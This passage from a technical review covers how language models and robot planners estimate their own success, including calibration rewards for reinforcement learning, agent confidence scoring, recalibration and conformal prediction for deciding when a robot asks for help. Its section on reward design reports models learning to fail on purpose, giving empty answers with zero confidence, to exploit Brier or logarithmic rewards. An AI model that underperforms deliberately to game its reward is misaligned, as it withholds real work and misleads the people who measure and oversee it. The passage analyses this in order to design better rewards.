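The outside forecaster should have the same information as the self-forecaster. Both should read the same bug report and explore the same repository, and either both or neither should see the target agent's record of past successes and failures. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that one forecaster had more information. Each model should forecast both agents' success so that the researcher can average the two self-advantages, as in the calculation for A and B. Averaging cancels any advantage a model has from being the better judge of code.

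The scoring should cover both the tasks on which the agents differ and the ordinary mix of tasks. The first set is the most sensitive to self-knowledge, and the second shows whether that self-knowledge is useful. Ashuach and colleagues came closest to this design, but they used probes and single questions.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' study offers a starting point for testing whether agents' forecasts reflect self-knowledge. Its two open models each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and researchers can read the activations of both. The published probes used each model's activations to predict its own runs. The study did not test whether a probe trained on each model's activations at the end of the prompt could predict the other model's success rates.

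## Can a model be trained to forecast its own success better?

Kadavath and colleagues showed that training can produce good forecasts, at least on trivia, by adding an extra output to their model. More recent work trains models to write more accurate numerical forecasts in their replies. Most of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices in highly rewarded attempts more likely.

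In the ordinary version, a correct result earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose the model also states a probability c with each attempt. If its true chance of success is p, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which doesn't depend on c. A model that states 99% on every task earns as much as one that states its true chances, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer accurate forecasts. A wrong guess also costs no more than a blank answer.

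*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence was almost always above 90% and had an AUROC of 0.50. ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because more of the confident answers were right. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

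### A reward that depends on the forecast

To encourage accurate forecasts, the expected reward has to be highest when c equals p. The Brier score has this property once its sign is reversed. With Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

A success has probability p and earns 1 − (1 − c)². A failure has probability 1 − p and earns 1 − c². The expected reward is therefore

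1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p + 2pc − c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when c = p. For a task with a true chance of 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 earns 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.79 − 0.36 = 0.43.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some reasonable-looking rewards are not proper, such as 1 − |c − Y|, which is one minus the distance between forecast and outcome. On the same task, a forecast of 0.3 earns 0.58 on average under this reward, and a forecast of 0 earns 0.70. Training with it would push forecasts towards 0 or 1.

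The derivation treats p as fixed, but a model in training can change p by failing on purpose. A perfect forecast on a task with a 0.3 chance of success earns an average Brier reward of 0.79, while a blank answer with a forecast of 0 always earns 1. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier reward alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

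They prevented this by adding the ordinary reward for correctness, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = Y − (c − Y)².

With an accurate forecast, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so a real attempt with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberate failure earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out that the Brier penalty can have at most the same weight as the reward for correctness if the combination is to reward both effort and accurate confidence. If the penalty has twice that weight, a model that accurately forecasts its probability of success, p, has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On any task it is more likely to fail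 than to solve, the model would then do better to fail on purpose and forecast failure, which gives a reward of zero.

A logarithmic penalty can also reward deliberate failure, even though it is a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to guess the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, whereas with the Brier penalty it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, so a flawed reward doesn't always lead to deliberate failure, but Tan and colleagues found models failing selectively on ordinary question sets.

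### Confidence in a single answer

In RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes what might be wrong and then states a probability, so the method trains confidence in an answer already given, not a forecast made beforehand. Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question so that the model's chances of success varied. For comparison, they also trained a separate classifier of the same size to judge the answers of a model trained on correctness alone.

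| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. A model could achieve most of RLCR's improvement in calibration there by learning only its average success rate. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with the correctness reward to 0.21 with RLCR, but a constant forecast of 63%, the average success rate, would have scored 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence of learning, since a constant forecast can't produce it. The forecasts ranked answers about as well on the other question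 sets, although their ECE of 0.21 there is still large.

The separate classifier did better after training on math problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR's confidence. Both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR's AUROC gains on HotpotQA were smaller for two other models, from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B.

Writing an analysis before stating a probability helped only a little by itself. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model trained on correctness alone from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

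Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, tried to make a model's confidence more accurate without rewarding that accuracy. After each answer, but before checking it, they asked the model whether it had succeeded. If its prediction was wrong, the attempt counted double in training under their default setting. On science questions, 34% of the answers the model expected to be right were wrong at the end of ordinary training, compared with 24% under the new method. Giving extra weight to all failures, whatever the model had predicted, lowered the figure to 25%. On tool-use tasks, the figure was 41% with ordinary training, 34% with the new method and 39% with extra weight for all failures. This measure also falls whenever a model starts solving more tasks, even if its predictions get no better, so a drop is weak evidence of better self-assessment.

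### Scoring every step by the outcome of the run

An agent must predict an outcome that may be dozens of steps away. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the Brier reward to this problem. At each step, the agent chose one action from a list and then wrote the probability, from 0 to 100, that the whole run would succeed. Training scored that number against the run's final result, not against whether the action was correct. Many different sequences of actions can complete a household chore, so there is often no single correct action.

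The method uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which an agent attempts the same task several times and training favors the attempts that did better than the group's average. GRPO already requires these attempts, so their results provide labels for the confidence statements at no extra cost. In training on live tasks, each group had six runs. The training signal for a step is

A = (Y − average Y in the group) + (r − average r in the group),

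where Y is the result of the run and r is the reward for that step's confidence. If two of the six runs succeed, the first part is +2/3 for every step of those two runs and −1/3 for every step of the other four. The second part depends on

r = [1 − (c − Y)²] + 0.1 × S + 0.2 × F.

F is 1 if the agent states its confidence in the required format and 0 otherwise. If the agent states 80% at a step, it earns 0.96 from the Brier part if the run succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Across many runs that reach the same situation, the Brier part is highest on average when the agent states the share of those runs that succeed.

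S is an optional term that discourages extreme or uniform forecasts. In one version it equals 4c(1 − c), where c is the forecast, and is highest at c = 0.5. Adding this term means the complete reward is no longer proper. If the true chance of success is p, the forecast that earns the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 0.18 when p is 0.057. Another version instead rewards distance from the group's average confidence.

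### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of its own earlier runs, with about 1,000 steps from each of three text environments: ALFWorld, the TextWorld adventure games and the simulated online shop WebShop. During this training, the agent saw the history up to a given step but didn't act in the environments. The reward combined the score for its confidence with a bonus for choosing the recorded action. The table gives the AUROC of several predictors on held-out recordings.

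| Predictor of the run's success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and length of output only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

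Training improved the ranking in all three environments. The starting scores were low partly because the untrained agent often failed to state a number, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%. The untrained agent scored 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld when only the steps with a stated number are included, so some of the improvement came from learning to state a number. The WebShop scores are based on about 20 successful steps.

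Step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence did on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Lin and colleagues found something similar with a simple step count. The trained confidence still ranked the steps better than chance after a statistical adjustment for both quantities, so it contained additional information. Before training, the adjusted scores were between 0.479 and 0.534.

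The last row covers token entropy, which requires no training and measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy in the untrained agent was a fairly good sign of success. On ALFWorld, it ranked steps better than the trained agent's stated confidence did. Measuring entropy requires access to token probabilities, and it became much less informative after training made the model's word choices more predictable.

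Hathidara also compared six ways of scoring confidence on WebShop, including the plain distance |c − Y|. Training with them gave AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882, and none was clearly best. Training without any confidence score gave 0.559. These results are consistent with the case for proper rules, because an improper rule can make forecasts too high or too low while still ranking successes above failures, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

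### Results on live tasks

In a second experiment, Hathidara trained the agent on the runs it generated in ALFWorld, then tested it on 128 new tasks. Four versions of the reward used the Brier score. Two of these, labeled "balanced", gave successes and failures equal total weight within a group. A control version rewarded only success and the correct format. The last two columns give the AUROC of confidence over the first three steps and at the first step alone, when the agent has picked an action but not seen its effect.

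| Training | Task success | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | AUROC, first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 0.562 |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 0.568 |
| Brier, pulled towards 0.5 | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.761 | 0.642 |
| Balanced Brier, pulled towards 0.5 | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.765 | 0.697 |
| Brier, pushed from group average | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.790 | 0.700 |
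| Balanced Brier, pushed from group average | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.737 | 0.670 |

The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions, with little change in task success. As Hathidara acknowledges, much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. Failed runs have more steps, which left only about 5% of steps in successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The two versions whose reward pulls confidence towards 0.5 ended at 16%, close to the 18% that this reward favors when the true rate is 5.7%.

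The Brier scores confirm that little of the improvement required distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Over all steps, they fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always stating the success rate would have scored in the same range. Over the first three steps, the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, only slightly better than a constant forecast, which would have scored roughly 0.16.

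The agent did become better at ranking. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara separated comparisons between tasks from comparisons between runs of the same task to find out what the agent had learned. Over the first three steps, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, didn't improve in any version.

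That is not a serious drawback for a self-forecast, which can only distinguish between tasks. The clearest change was at the first step. In a separate check with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent's first forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks, and its forecasts began to differ between tasks only after it saw the result of an action. After training, its first forecast was already somewhat informative. One would expect this from groups in which all six runs fail, because they teach the agent to forecast a low chance of success on that task from the start, even though they contain no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

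Training helps less if the user can wait for three steps. If she then continued only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence so far, 36% of the runs would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% or 36% with the trained ones. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent learned about itself, because Hathidara didn't train a different model on the same outcomes. That model might have learned equally well which chores are hard.

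Each live version had only one training run, so differences between the four could be due to chance. Repeating the training in TextWorld gave an ambiguous result. The within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks available for comparison, but the trained agent scored only 0.506 overall, below the control's 0.517. On WebShop, fewer than 2% of live runs succeeded, too few to measure an effect.

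### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

The AUROC of Hathidara's largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 0.697 to 0.729 on ALFWorld after training, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence from larger models comes from answering single questions. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B without a reward. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained each model to give the most common answer along with that probability.

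On new questions of the kinds used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On GSM8K, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the higher AUROC didn't come from better answers. Smaller gains carried over to medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested a judgment closer to a self-forecast. The model was shown two questions, selected one as the one it was more likely to answer correctly, and only then answered both. Training on either stated confidence or these choices didn't reliably improve the other, while training on both improved the model more broadly. Training a model to judge its finished answers therefore may not give an engineer useful forecasts before the work starts.

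### Comparison with recalibration

Recalibrating on past outcomes also reduces overconfidence, without training the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applied Platt scaling to two 3-billion-parameter models, fitting the curve on half of their answers and testing it on the other half. In four combinations of model and question set, ECE fell from 0.18–0.57 to 0.01–0.04. These reductions are as large as those from RLCR or from Hathidara's training on live tasks.

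In two papers, rescaling the forecasts did not change their order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted Platt curve rose in all 22 combinations of model and task, so every ranking stayed the same. In an extreme case from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for medical exam questions was about 48, which compressed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%.

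Better ranking was therefore the only benefit that required training. On HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.19 higher than that of ordinary training. For Hathidara's live agents, the gain in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 over the first three steps. The gain has to justify the cost of training, and the user needs a model they can train.

Training for calibration and recalibrating afterwards also work together. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that also trained calibration, then recalibrated both models. Training for calibration gave larger and more consistent improvements than recalibration alone, and doing both usually gave the lowest calibration error. Recalibration is also useful when a trained model is used on a new kind of task. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR still had an ECE of 0.21 but an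 AUROC of 0.68, so a modest number of labeled results from the new task could correct the overall level of its forecasts.

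## How does a robot use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help?

A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. If the robot always picks the likelier bowl, it will sometimes be wrong, but it isn't much use if it asks about every instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system with a rule for choosing between acting and asking. The rule relies on conformal prediction, which uses labeled past cases to build sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

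Recalibration and conformal prediction both use past cases, but recalibration replaces each score with a better probability, while conformal prediction computes a cutoff for the existing scores.

### Listing and scoring the options

KnowNo gives a language model the person's instruction, a text description of the scene listing the objects the robot has detected, and a few examples. The model (Google's PaLM 2-L in most of the experiments) writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is correct, reads the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescales the five probabilities so that they add up to 1.

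Scoring each option by its letter, as in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, keeps different wordings of the same option from splitting its probability. It also keeps a longer description of an action from scoring lower just because its probability is a product over more tokens. Ren and colleagues got poor results when they calibrated on the probabilities of whole sentences instead.

### The threshold

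To find the cutoff, the researchers collect N cases and label the right option in each. For every case they compute

κ = 1 − (score of the right option),

which is large when the model gave the right option little probability. If the user allows an error rate of ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new case, the program forms a prediction set from every option that scores at least 1 − q. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks for help.

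Suppose there are 19 labeled cases and the target is 90%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest value of κ. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps the options that score at least 0.3. The table shows which options the robot keeps for three possible pairs of scores for the bowls, with the rest of the probability spread over the other options.

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
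|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Both | Asks which bowl |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | Plastic only | Puts the plastic bowl in |
| 0.28 | 0.27 | Neither | Asks, with no option to offer |

The 90% comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 values are sorted. It falls in one of the first 18 places with probability 18/20, in which case the right option scores at least 0.3 and stays in the set.

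The guarantee doesn't require accurate scores. If a model's scores were nearly useless, the right options in the labeled cases would often have low scores, so the cutoff would be low. The robot would keep many options and ask almost every time, but the right option would still be in the set at the promised rate. Better scores lead to fewer questions. If the scores equal the true probabilities, no other method with the same guarantee keeps fewer options on average.

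A stricter target needs more labeled cases, because k can't exceed N. A 90% target needs at least nine, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The guarantee is also an average over all the collections of labeled cases the researchers might have gathered. A collection with too few hard cases sets the cutoff too high for every later decision. Under the formula Ren and colleagues use for this effect, with 19 cases, one collection in a hundred would give a true rate of about 70% or less instead of 90%. With 400 cases, the 70% rises to about 86%. They used 400 and tightened the calibration slightly so that the target would hold for 99% of possible collections. Labeling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

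### Tasks with several steps

A robot that clears three items from a table has to choose correctly three times. If each set contained the right option 90% of the time and the misses were independent, all three sets would do so only 73% of the time. Each action also changes what the robot sees next, so later steps don't come from the same distribution as separately labeled ones, and the counting argument fails.

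Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating the whole sequence as one case. Its score is the lowest score that the right option received at any step. If the right options scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.4 and its κ is 0.6. The researchers compute q from labeled sequences in the usual way, and the robot applies the same cutoff at every step. This works because

lowest score ≥ 1 − q exactly when every score ≥ 1 − q.

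If the lowest-scoring right option in a sequence makes the cutoff, the right options at all the other steps do too. With a 90% target, at least 90% of sequences therefore keep the right option at every step, and the robot doesn't need to know the later steps in advance.

The labeled sequences assume that the robot chose the right option at each earlier step. This matches actual use, because a robot with the right option in its set either takes it or learns it from the person. Once a set leaves out the right option, the task already counts as a failure, so later steps can't break the guarantee.

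The disadvantage is that the robot asks more questions on longer tasks. The lowest of ten scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three, which lowers the cutoff and lets more options through.

Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, such as when a person asks for a soda and there is both a Coke and a Sprite on the table. The researchers then calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest score, and the guarantee applies to that option. The robot still asks for help when its set contains both drinks, even though either would be acceptable.

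### Results on physical robots

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person, who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and candy. The prompt included only some of these preferences. In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in a drawer or a bin. Some of its instructions were ambiguous. One was to dispose of "it" because it was rotten, after a mention of an apple and a bottle of water.

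The comparison method, Simple Set, uses the same scores but no labeled cases. It adds options in order of score until the total passes a chosen level. The researchers set that level in simulation so that both methods would produce equally good plans and differ mainly in the amount of help they used. They aimed for 75% success in sorting and 85% in the kitchen.

| Task and method | Plan success | Task success | Average options kept | Trials with help |
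|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0% |

KnowNo's plan success was close to the target in both tasks, but the robot needed a lot of help. In sorting, it asked for help in all but about four of its 50 trials and at 58% of all steps, compared with 72% of steps for Simple Set.

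In the kitchen trials, the robot's first choice was right 62% of the time. Someone who knew exactly when that choice was wrong could have raised plan success to 87% by stepping in on about a quarter of the trials, but KnowNo asked for help on two thirds. Some of the extra questions were sensible because the instruction was ambiguous, even though the robot's first choice happened to be right. Others may result from the method, which limits the average number of options the robot keeps, not how often it asks for help. The robot asks one question whether it keeps two options or five. Ren and colleagues suggest optimizing for fewer interruptions as future work.

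They compared more methods in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to"). With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest to the target overall, and at some success rates it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Asking the model to state whether it was "Certain" or "Uncertain" worked well at some success rates, but didn't let the user choose the rate. Asking it to write out the prediction set gave the worst results. Another method counted how often the model chose each option over 20 different prompts. It needed little help when the target success rate was low, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenes the model never chose the right option.

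A further test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which produced worse scores because it favored the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. On the kitchen tasks, without the physical robot, its plan success was still 0.87, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones. A cutoff set with data from one household may be wrong for another where people phrase their requests differently or own more bowls.

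It also assumes that people answer truthfully and correctly. If they gave the wrong answer to 5% of the questions in the kitchen experiment, the failure rate could rise by up to 3.4 percentage points (0.05 × 0.67).

The model relies on the description of the scene it is given. If the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the model may choose it with a high score, and the robot won't ask for help. Finally, the robot may fail to carry out a correct plan. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

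Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over cases with and without help. The kitchen robot had an error allowance of 15% and acted without help in 33% of trials. If all the permitted errors fell in those trials, the failure rate among them would be

0.15 / 0.33 ≈ 45%,

and the guarantee would still hold. The measured plan success of 0.87 lowers this only to 39% (0.13/0.33).

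These are upper limits, and the true rate was probably lower. But errors in unassisted cases are more dangerous, because a person the robot asks for help can stop it when the right option isn't in the set, while a robot acting alone could put the metal bowl in the microwave. A user who mainly worries about such accidents needs a limit on errors among the unassisted cases, which conformal prediction in this form doesn't provide.

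### The next step and the whole task

The score of 0.85 for the plastic bowl is the model's probability that this option is the right next step, not a forecast of its own success. A robot can choose the right bowl and then drop it. With two plastic bowls on the counter, it may also be able to put either one in the microwave but unable to tell which one the person wants. This uncertainty comes from the instruction, and a human helper would be unsure too. So asking which bowl to use isn't evidence that the robot knows anything about its own abilities, and it can apply the rule without such knowledge.

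The user chooses the 85% target, and it is the same for a simple request and a confusing one, so it isn't a self-forecast either. As a forecast, it would be as uninformative as the constant forecast in the scoring example. The number of options kept varies by case, but it measures how unclear the next step is. An operator who wanted to hand over the tasks the robot is likely to fail would also need an estimate of its success.

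### Teams of robots

The number of options grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can take 28 actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and three have 21,952. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this by having the robots choose one at a time. Each robot's language model receives the task, the history and the choices other robots have already made in the current round, then scores its own 28 actions. A round with two robots therefore takes 56 scores instead of 784. The planner, S-ATLAS, treats all the robots' choices as one sequence and calibrates on the lowest score in it, as KnowNo does for the steps of a single robot.

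Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 110 simulated household missions with teams of one to 15 robots. A typical mission was to take the bread, apple and tomato to the table and the potato to the sink, while one robot had to avoid picking up a knife. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, 94.6% of the plans were correct and the robots asked a person for help with 4.4% of their choices. With a target of 95%, 96.6% of the plans were correct and the robots asked for help with 8.1% of choices. Robots using weaker models asked more often. At the 90% target, they asked for help with 8.9% of choices when using Llama 3 8B and 25% when using Llama 2 7B.

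These rates look far better than KnowNo's partly because they are measured per choice rather than per mission. A team of 15 robots makes 30 choices in two rounds. If each choice had a 4.4% chance of needing help, independently of the others, about three in four missions of that length would include at least one question. The missions also named their objects and destinations plainly, whereas KnowNo's tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

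For teams of two, where a direct comparison is possible, Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS against a version of KnowNo that scored all 784 joint actions.

| Model and target | Help rate, one robot at a time | Help rate, joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, 90% | 8% | 30% |

Each question from the joint planner covers both robots, so it might be fairer to double the rates for S-ATLAS, though they would still be lower in every row. Planning took three or four minutes with S-ATLAS, compared with 23 or 24 with the joint planner.

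KnowNo normally has the model propose a few options instead of scoring every possible action, but this worked poorly for teams of robots. When GPT-3.5 proposed four joint actions, at least one was valid in 95% of steps for a single robot, 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. Asking for up to ten proposals barely helped the team of three. Option E ("an option not listed here") in principle covers steps where no proposal is valid, but a person would then have to do most of the planning.

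S-ATLAS also lets the robots choose again in a different order before one of them asks a person for help, since the new order may leave every prediction set with a single option. In one mission, a robot's set included both going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Reordering resolved the ambiguity in two of the five missions in which Wang and colleagues tried it.

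They argue this preserves the guarantee because the labeled sequences can include different orders. But a robot that keeps reordering until one option is left isn't using a random order, and each attempt is another chance for the set to contain only a wrong option. The success rates above come from runs without reordering, so they don't show whether reordering is safe.

Like KnowNo, S-ATLAS assumes that the robots carry out every action without error. Its success rates are for plans, and the simulations don't show how many missions a real team would complete.

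### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones, and this assumption no longer holds when a robot moves to a new home. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change with language models answering ordinary questions. They computed the cutoff on one of 17 school and professional subjects and tested it on another, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. They did this for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models. For every model, the rate was well below 90% in some pairs, and for several models it was below 90% in more than half.

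Their repair gives more weight to the labeled cases that look most like the new ones. It needs examples of the new questions but not their answers. A classifier learns to tell new questions from old ones, using a numerical summary of each text. If p is its probability that a labeled question belongs to the new group, the weight of that question is

w = p / (1 − p) × (number of old questions / number of new questions).

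Suppose four of the 19 labeled cases from the bowl example resemble the robot's new home. Those four get a weight of 3 each, and the other 15 get a weight of 1 each. The method adds one more weight, equal to the largest, for the unknown new case. The weights total 15 + 12 + 3 = 30, and 90% of that is 27. To find the threshold q, the method now adds up the cases' weights in order from the smallest κ to the largest, and q is the κ at which the sum reaches 27.

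If the four similar cases also have the four highest κ values, the total reaches 27 only at the 19th case, so q is the largest κ instead of the 18th. If q is 0.92, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.08. With scores of 0.85 and 0.10, it now keeps both options and asks for help, where before it would have acted. With equal weights, the calculation gives the ordinary rule.

On the 272 pairs, the weighting raised the typical coverage for every model, with modestly larger sets. It helped most where the ordinary method had missed its target by the most. But the guarantee is weaker than the original one. Coverage can still fall below 90%, by an amount that depends on how differently the model scores the right answers to old and new questions that look alike. The larger sets would also make a robot ask for help more often.

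Restoring the average doesn't limit errors when the system acts alone. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured these errors. They gave two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, questions with a fixed list of answers, such as what topic a news story covers or what the purpose of a bank customer's message is. They then introduced new subjects, changed how common each answer was, or reworded and added options. The conformal method answered only when one option remained, which corresponds to a robot acting without asking for help.

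The alternative was to choose a threshold by the error rate among answered cases. The researchers tried thresholds on labeled cases, starting with the strictest. For each one, they counted the errors among the cases the model would answer and computed an upper limit on the true error rate, with 90% confidence. They moved to a looser threshold as long as this limit stayed below the target, and stopped the first time it didn't. The table gives averages over nine changed conditions with a 10% target. The last column shows how many of each model's 27 tests had more than 10% wrong answers.

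| Method | Smaller model: answered / wrong | Larger model: answered / wrong | Tests over 10% (smaller, larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 53.6% / 24.5% | 73.8% / 12.1% | 14, 9 |
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 43.4% / 16.0% | 55.5% / 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned score | 37.9% / 6.4% | 55.8% / 4.8% | 5, 3 |

The larger model's result is consistent with the conformal guarantee. It answered 73.8% of cases and got 12.1% of those wrong, so wrong answers made up roughly 9% of all cases, within the 10% allowance. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 13%, which is above the allowance, so the change in conditions probably contributed too.

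When the smaller model used the highest probability as its score, its average error exceeded the target even with a certified threshold. A highest probability of 0.6 means something different with four options than with 77. The learned score also used the number of options and the gap between the two highest probabilities, and it brought the average error below the target for both models. The error still exceeded 10% in some of the changed conditions, because the certificate applies only to conditions like those in the labeled cases.

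Certifying a low error rate also takes a lot of data. Even with no errors, it takes 22 answered cases to certify an error rate below 10% and 45 to certify one below 5%. A robot that acts alone a third of the time would need about 135 labeled cases to get those 45. Saeed and colleagues certified one version of the method only on ordinary conditions. With a 5% target, that version answered none of the changed questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

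No threshold can make up for scores that rank the cases badly. On two of the sets with many options, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of answers wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. A score based only on how far a question was from the familiar ones also predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

Removing the correct option from the list made every remaining answer wrong, but with conformal sets the smaller model abstained on only 36% of these questions and the larger on 27%. A robot that didn't abstain would carry out one of the wrong actions on its list. KnowNo's option E is meant to prevent that, provided the model gives it enough probability when no other option fits.

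Other agents can change the scores even when the task stays the same. S-ATLAS accounts for some of this effect by calibrating each robot on prompts that include its teammates' correct choices. For models calibrated alone, Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when all the other agents gave the same wrong answer. Recalibrating on such cases restored coverage, but the system then acted without asking for help on only 3.6% of these items, down from 9.2%.

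## How are self-forecasts used to accept, decline or pass on a task?

Suppose a company gains G when an agent completes a task and loses L when the agent fails. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, while declining is worth nothing. The company should therefore accept the task when

p > L / (G + L).

The threshold is 0.5 if a failure costs as much as a success earns, and 0.9 if a faulty patch costs nine times what a good one earns. The cost of running the agent reduces G and adds to L.

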